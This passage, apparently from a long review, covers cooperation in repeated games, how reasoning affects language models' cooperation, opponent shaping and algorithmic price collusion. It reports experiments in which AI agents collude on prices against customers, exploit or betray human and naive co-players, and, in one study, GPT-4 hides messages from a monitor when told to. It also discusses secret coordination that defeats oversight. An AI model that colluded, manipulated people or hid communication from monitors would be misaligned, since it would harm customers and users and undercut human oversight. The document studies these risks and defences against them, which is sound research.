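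If everyone either always defects or plays tit-for-tat, a higher chance of another round lowers the share of tit-for-tat players needed to make tit-for-tat the better choice. With a 75% chance, a tit-for-tat player whose partner always defects averages 3.25 points per round less than a defector would, but one whose partner plays tit-for-tat averages 16.75 more. Tit-for-tat is then the better choice if more than about 16% of the others play it. With a 50% chance, the loss is 6.5 points and the gain is 10.5, so the threshold rises to 38%.

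The researchers estimated that the lower scorers used constant defection 44% of the time in the last five games of the longer version, although a reciprocal strategy would have earned them about 28% more. The higher scorers used it less than 5% of the time. In the shorter version, the lower scorers used constant defection 77% of the time, but in that version it was their best reply to the rest of the group.

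The lower scorers also defected more often after a round of mutual cooperation. This gained them 2 points immediately, but their partners usually responded by defecting. Proto and colleagues compared the mistake to goal neglect, in which people know a rule but fail to follow it. In Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by abandoning mutual cooperation, both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept cooperating.

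*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022) reports a later experiment in which 214 people played in groups that were either separated by score or mixed. In the first 20 games, people in lower-scoring sessions cooperated about 22% less often than people in mixed sessions, and people in higher-scoring sessions about 10% more often. The mixed sessions then caught up with the higher-scoring ones, but the lower-scoring sessions did not. Overall, mixing the groups raised cooperation and average earnings, although the higher scorers lost from it while the lower scorers gained.

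The higher scorers also forgave defections more slowly in mixed groups than among themselves. In the researchers' model, players who make more mistakes lead the whole population towards harsher strategies. A good reasoner may therefore cooperate less because its partners reason badly.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that telling players each other's intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it lowered more intelligent players' trust in less able partners. In the battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, it disrupted coordination when the payoffs were fairly equal, because the more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred.

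### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared such models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could keep 100 points or give them to a partner, who would receive 200. In their public goods game, four players each chose whether to contribute 100 points, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the four. A contributor thus got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a single round:

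| Models (without reasoning, with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, same model with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in every family, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude with reasoning cooperated far more than DeepSeek-V3 without it. Most of the comparisons are also between two different models, which may differ in more than their reasoning.

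Li and Shirado had better evidence from GPT-4o alone. When they made the model write out its reasoning in 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer also reduced cooperation by more than half. But the prompts did not tell the model what to aim for, and in one example it added a selfish goal to its calculation, with a fifth step that was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

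In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 points to give away. On average, GPT-4o gave 50 points, o1 gave 42 and DeepSeek-R1 gave 28. Better forecasts cannot explain these differences, because the player has no response to predict.

The researchers also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's cooperation declined and the whole group earned less. This was a weak test of foresight, because the researchers did not tell the models in advance that the game would be repeated, only that future interactions were uncertain.

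*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a longer game with rewards and punishments. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups. Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among them. In one group, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it put in.

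Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4, and 69% of its contributions were 5 tokens or fewer. In GPT-4o's classification of the models' stated reasons, agents whose cooperation declined cited equilibrium strategies and free-riding more often, while agents whose cooperation grew appealed more to the common good.

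The results for o3-mini, another reasoning model, complicate the conclusion. Its contributions rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, but its earnings per round fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then to 37.0. The high-effort earnings figure, which comes from a single run, is below the 40 it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished. At higher effort, the agents used more punishment relative to rewards, which probably explains part of the loss.

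The game also limited how well the agents could reciprocate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so an agent could not tell which of the others had treated it well in earlier rounds. It could still respond to the group's behaviour or to someone's contribution in the current round.

Reasoning can reduce cooperation even when a model has a long record of its partner's behaviour. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compared the same models with and without written reasoning. When Llama-3.3-70B could see 80 past rounds of a trust game, it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. The paper chose this game because it produced the model's largest drop, so the figure is a worst case. According to the paper, a long history contains more defections, and a model that reasons treats them as grounds for retaliation.

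### Changing the game instead of the reasoner

A model that aims to maximise its own points should defect in a single prisoner's dilemma. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave this goal to six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning (counted as two models). In four dilemmas played once, all the models except GPT-4o consistently defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games. The two newer models without built-in reasoning also defected, so reasoning at the time of the decision was not necessary for defection.

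The researchers then added four arrangements under which cooperation can be an equilibrium for selfish players. In the repetition arrangement, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. In the reputation arrangement, they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. Mediation let players have a third party choose for them by a published rule, and contracts let them agree to payments that depended on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

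In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | — |
| Reputation, also the records of past partners | 0.227 | — |
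| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Changing partners roughly halved the benefit of repetition. Tewolde and colleagues proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four arrangements, so the models failed to reach an available outcome. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. They also did worse with more information about past partners, although in theory such information helps a player tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

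Agents have much less to infer under a contract. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection pays 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If a contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 2, the defector ends with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that such contracts work well because their effect on a model's incentives is easy to work out. He also warns that the ranking applies to these particular versions of each arrangement. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do better.

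The selection results show that cooperation can survive competition between selfish players. Without an arrangement to encourage cooperation, selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. When games were repeated, selection favoured models that sustained cooperation with each other. The simulation changed only each model's share of the population, so no model became a better reasoner.

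Gemini 3 Flash provides a more direct test of reasoning because the researchers could switch its reasoning on and off. Under repetition, it scored 0.627 with reasoning and 0.650 without. Under mediation, it scored 0.868 with reasoning and 0.853 without. Neither difference is larger than the uncertainty in the scores. However, the scores measure how much the model earned against the whole mix of players, not how often it cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that companies now train even non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models, which would make the comparison less clean.

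A model can also have a selfish reason to cooperate in a single round if it expects the other player to make the same choice. With the payoffs in the contract example, cooperating has the higher expected payoff if the chance of a matching choice is above 75%. This argument relies on treating one's own choice as evidence about the other player's, which many decision theorists reject.

Cuhel, Za and Panos (2026) studied seven frontier models over more than 200,000 decisions in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*. They found that models' beliefs about whether a partner will choose as they do affect their own choices. When a partner's choices matched their own, models cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves. Their apparent loyalty to copies was therefore a response to the expected match.

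*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gave models a similarity score from 0% to 100% before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation generally rose with the score, and more reasoning effort brought the models' behaviour closer to the paper's formal theory. More reasoning can therefore support cooperation in this setting. But Tewolde reports that the models responded similarly whether the score came from a meaningful comparison or an arbitrary one, and that they overestimated their similarity to other models.

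### Goals, training and familiar games

Differences in cooperation between models often have little to do with how well they reason. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models. Their coordination scores were fairly close, between 0.62 and 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Anthropic's four frontier models, for example, all had cooperation rates between 69% and 71.5%. The most likely cause is the companies' different training methods, though the comparison does not show which part of the training matters.

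Prompts can have an equally large effect. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna for all five players in a game about collecting apples and cleaning. The researchers turned the model into a cooperator or a defector by changing only one item in its instructions, telling it either to care about the whole group or to pursue its own interest. Cuhel and colleagues found that even an instruction to be rational moved different model families in opposite directions.

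Some models respond to how a game is labelled more than to its payoffs. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The larger models cooperated nearly all the time when the moves were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", even after the researchers rescaled the payoffs. When the moves were renamed "Circle" and "Square", all four models played an irregular mixture of the two. High cooperation under the familiar labels was therefore not evidence that the models understood the incentives.

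*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a game in which cooperation is best for everyone to check whether models understood their task. The reasoning models it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated every time, while the non-reasoning models did not. In the main experiment, the reasoning models also responded more strongly to their partner's strategy. They were better at telling when cooperation was worthwhile, which a count of cooperative moves would not show.

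But reasoning models can also treat a situation as competitive when it is not. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents could help each other without losing anything, and they did best by always helping. Yet plans to withhold information or bargain with it appeared in 39.3% of the private reasoning of OpenAI's o3, and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Such plans were also rare for GPT-4.1-mini, but it did poorly because it was not competent enough at the task.

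The newest models still differ in what motivates them. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 in situations where a model could earn credits and its choice could affect whether another AI instance kept running. Making the choices public had little effect on Fable 5.1, and the paper concludes that the model's cooperation mostly did not depend on expected benefits. When the researchers told it that the evaluation would be repeated, it valued credits for its own copies more than credits for others. The other models tried harder to maximise their immediate credits when told of the repetition, whereas a far-sighted agent in a repeated dilemma would normally do the opposite.

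### How to isolate reasoning ability

A fair test would use one model and vary only how much it reasons. The instructions would have to state the model's goal, since extra reasoning could otherwise lead it to adopt a different one. The model would also need the same information about the other player and the chance of another round, however much it reasons.

The test should disguise the game. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) defines a fair disguise as one that can change the story and the names of the moves but keeps every player's payoffs the same for each combination of moves. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) adds versions with new payoffs, including a repeated dilemma in which cooperating is always the better move. When the payoffs change, a model that works from them will change its behaviour, while one that relies on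 memory will tend to keep playing the familiar way.

Such controls are more convincing than a model's own explanations. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against classic strategies, and the models finished in the middle or near the top. The paper argues that the models were reasoning, not just remembering, partly because they had distinct styles and explained how they were adapting to opponents. But different training could also produce distinct styles, and a model's explanation may not describe what caused its choice.

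The co-players should include fixed strategies for which researchers can calculate the best reply. With the usual payoffs and a long enough game, a selfish model should cooperate with tit-for-tat and defect against a player that tosses a coin, so better reasoning should increase cooperation in the first case and reduce it in the second. The average cooperation rate across both could stay the same even if the model's reasoning had improved a great deal.

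Two reasoners that play well against fixed strategies might still defect against each other, because mutual reciprocity and mutual defection can both be equilibria. The researchers would also have to pair copies at each level of reasoning, and pair strong reasoners with weak ones. If stronger reasoners cooperated more with each other in long games but not in single rounds, foresight would be the likely cause. If they also cooperated more in single rounds, the extra reasoning might have changed their goal or led them to expect the other player to make the same choice.

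## 2020–2026: the debate over whether shaping skill makes AI safer

An AI system that can influence how others learn could help systems deployed by companies and governments avoid mutual defection. It could also manipulate people, or cooperate with other AI systems at people's expense. Since 2020, researchers have argued for developing this skill and described how it could do harm, often in the same papers.

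### The case for cooperative skill

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argued that researchers should work directly on cooperation because machines will increasingly act for particular people, whose interests partly conflict. One example is a self-driving car that needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car may make room, but only if it can trust the first car to keep crossing and not stay in front of it.

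Many ways of producing cooperation require control over both sides. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of risks from interacting AI systems, notes that changing agents' objectives or giving them all the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop the agents independently. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, shaping could in theory make another learner cooperate "even if you have no control over its design or objectives". The foundation also expects most people and companies to prefer an assistant that protects their interests over one that always puts the common good first.

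Agents that fail to cooperate can lose the resources they share. The survey describes a test in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake and a pasture. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases. The test did not include shaping agents, so it does not show whether shaping would have saved the resource.

Khan and colleagues, who created the shaping method SHAPER, wrote that "Shaping can be used for good and bad". They argued for continuing the research because shaping had replaced mutual defection with tit-for-tat, and because preventing misuse requires understanding how shaping works. They also thought it was unlikely to cause immediate harm at such an early stage. Their own results showed both good and bad effects: SHAPER raised both players' rewards in one game, but in another it left a naive learner far worse off than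 mutual defection would have.

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized more generally that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall. By definition, cooperation benefits those who cooperate, so any harm must come from its effects on others. Gains in coercive skill should largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. In biological and cultural evolution, larger cooperative structures seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. These arguments come from theory and history, and the chess comparison assumes that both sides improve.

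### People in the naive learner's place

If only one side gets better at shaping, it may exploit the other, as M-FOS and DUOS exploited naive learners. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks* describes opponent shaping as dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm. It warns that a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would be much more dangerous if it were good at influencing others.

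In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found that researchers had not yet really applied shaping to language models or real-world settings. By the end of that year, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* had reported a shaper exploiting its co-player. The co-player was another language model, so extending the result to people relies on analogy.

A few experiments have tested related methods on people. The Good Shepherd agent was trained on simulated learners and rewarded for raising their welfare, and it also raised people's welfare when it divided a common fund. In 2020 Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained neural networks to imitate how people learn in simple laboratory games. They then trained other agents to influence those networks and tested the agents on people. In a trust game, an agent rewarded for its own earnings built people's trust and then betrayed it, while one rewarded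 for fairness led people to more equal outcomes.

So agents trained on simulated learners can influence people, and the agents' objective determines whether people benefit. It is much less clear how dangerous self-interested shapers are. No published test of LOLA, M-FOS, SHAPER, DUOS or Advantage Alignment seems to have used human co-players. People may also be harder to exploit than naive learners. Students who played against fixed extortionate programs often gave up money to punish them, but gave in when they knew they were playing a computer and the game was long.

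There is more direct evidence that slower software can also be exploited. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) matched language models against standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. When the standard algorithms learn only from their own profits, they can take between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near competitive prices. The language models adapted faster and profited by undercutting them. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what each of their own alternative prices would have earned. Customers benefit from such undercutting and would be hurt by cooperation between the sellers, so exploiting a slower seller can help people outside the game.

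### How pricing programs learn to punish

Two competing sellers face a social dilemma. Both earn more if both charge high prices, but each can gain by undercutting the other. Keeping prices high is cooperation between the sellers, but the customers who pay those prices are not players in the game.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had pairs of programs set prices using a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the last period, which gave it 225 possible situations. For every price in every situation, it kept an estimate of the profit it could expect from then on. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random. After each period, it moved the estimate for the price it had just charged towards the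 profit it had earned plus the discounted estimate for its best next price.

The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude, yet their profits typically rose 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither undercut the other, the researchers forced one program to lower its price for one period and watched the response.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.78, a common outcome in the experiment, and one cuts its price to 1.58. With the experiment's demand formula, the cut raises that seller's profit by about 10% in the same period. The other seller then lowers its price to about 1.54, and the first charges almost the same price and earns over a fifth less than before the cut. Prices gradually recover, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduces the first seller's discounted profit by about 3%. Across the experiment, punishment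 made price cuts unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

This is reciprocity, with forgiveness after a short punishment. It depends on the conditions that sustain reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma. When the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, they charged close to competitive prices.

In these pricing experiments, reciprocity emerged without shaping. Each program treated its rival as part of its surroundings, so both were naive learners. Reciprocity can therefore harm outsiders even when neither side predicts how the other will learn. A shaping agent might reach the same outcome faster or impose it on a rival, but the experiments did not test one.

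Other researchers have questioned how likely such collusion is in practice. Q-learning programs took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn to collude in these experiments, and later work found that collusion depends on how the programs explore and whether they are alike. When Bichler and colleagues paired seven other standard algorithms in their market, 25 of the 28 pairings ended near competitive prices after 10 million periods. Their market was less favourable to collusion than Calvano and colleagues' because customers saw the sellers' products as identical.

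High prices are also not enough to show reciprocity. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) describes two short-sighted firms that update their pricing algorithms independently and have no way to collude, but repeatedly reach collusive prices. The forced price cut is therefore important because it tests whether a seller that cheats is punished.

### Language models as sellers

Language models can set prices without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave two GPT-4 agents the prices of the last 100 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. The agents could not communicate, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion. Within 300 periods they were charging more than the competitive price, and with one set of instructions their combined profit came close to a monopolist's. The result also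 held with GPT-5.2.

When one agent cut its price, the other tended to respond with lower prices for several periods. The agents occasionally mentioned price wars in their written plans, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether these plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues reran games from earlier points, replacing an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more, so its prices depended partly on the expectation of retaliation.

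Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether this survives when sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1 agents and varied how far ahead each agent's instructions told it to look. "Patient" agents had a long horizon:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to market data | 7% |
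| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or information, and when there were four or more of them. A difference in model size did not weaken it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. This gap in ability helped both sellers at their customers' expense, though in another game it might lead to exploitation.

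The way a company uses a model also affects prices. Bichler and colleagues found that two language models kept prices high when each chose a price every period after seeing the full price history. When the models instead received summaries and assigned probabilities to a range of prices every 25 periods, prices fell towards the competitive level.

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms raised their margins by 28% in markets with two stations. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the algorithms. This fits learned collusion, but companies rarely reveal how their software works, and price data alone cannot show whether it learned to punish rivals for cutting prices.

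Agents that can talk may not need to learn collusion by trial and error. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents.

### Cooperation against human oversight

Some proposals for controlling AI use one system to check another, and these fail if the two cooperate against the people relying on them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which, 26% of the time, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model without an equally capable monitor noticing. The researchers had told the model to hide the messages, so the experiment didn't test whether it would choose to do so on its own.

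Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Secret coordination may look like ordinary conversation even to someone who can read every message. They acknowledge that many of the threats they are trying to anticipate have not yet been widely observed.

### Promises and threats

A system that can make credible promises can usually also make credible threats. Dafoe and colleagues point out that understanding another agent also helps to find its weaknesses, and that learning to recognise honest messages can help an agent write convincing lies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which is more profitable if victims believe paying will restore their data.

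Banning punishment would not solve this, since tit-for-tat relies on it as much as extortion does. The two strategies differ in how much the agent demands.

Dafoe and colleagues' argument that coercive skills cancel out is strongest when threats only transfer wealth. For destructive threats, they rely on deterrence, citing the restraint of nuclear powers. The Chicken experiments are a counterexample in a small game, since two equally skilled LOLA agents usually crashed.

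### Protecting people without improving coercion

Shaping skill can also protect the agents that have it. Language models trained with Advantage Alignment resisted exploitation better than a much larger model without that training. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2 Mixed Motive Settings* argues that companies have clear financial reasons to build agents that resist exploitation, so merely friendly agents are unlikely to be the only ones in use. *Cooperative AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that researchers in other fields are already developing the dangerous skills, and that cooperative AI researchers should study how to encourage their beneficial uses.

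An agent can resist exploitation without being able to exploit others. Tit-for-tat, for example, never outscores its co-player and never falls behind by more than the payoff difference from a single round. Protection is therefore a good reason to train agents to withdraw cooperation when others defect, but a weaker reason to train them to plan how to influence another agent's learning.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends testing agents with many kinds of co-player, including hostile ones. Tests of shaping agents should also include naive learners, because both DUOS and COALA-PG cooperated with their own kind while exploiting simpler agents. A test that used only copies would have made them look safe. Training with varied partners does not prevent this exploitation by itself, since COALA-PG agents had naive learners in their training pool and still extorted them.

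Tests also need to measure effects on people outside the game. Pricing studies do this by comparing prices with the competitive level, which exposes cooperation that would look like a success if researchers measured only the sellers' profits. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators should examine how companies deploy pricing agents, as well as the agents' models and instructions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts human anti-collusion methods to AI. Instructions may also help, since Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded when told to avoid collusion.

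A more ambitious aim is to develop skills that help cooperation more than coercion. This is a form of differential development, advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Dafoe and colleagues suggest several candidates. One is communication without commitment, since an agent can ignore such messages if they do not help it. Trusted mediators and hardware that verifies observations make honesty easier without making lies more convincing. Contracts that both sides must accept may be safer than commitments that one side can impose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also proposes identifiers for AI agents, so that they can build reputations. An agent could become known for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from carrying them out and avoid being punished for it.

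Contracts have some experimental support. In the CoopEval tests, they raised language models' joint payoffs more than repetition or reputation did. The tests did not measure whether contracts also made coercion easier, and did not include outsiders. Two sellers could use the same kind of contract to penalise price cuts, and it would work for the same reason. The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion, and that differential development in this field is still an open question.
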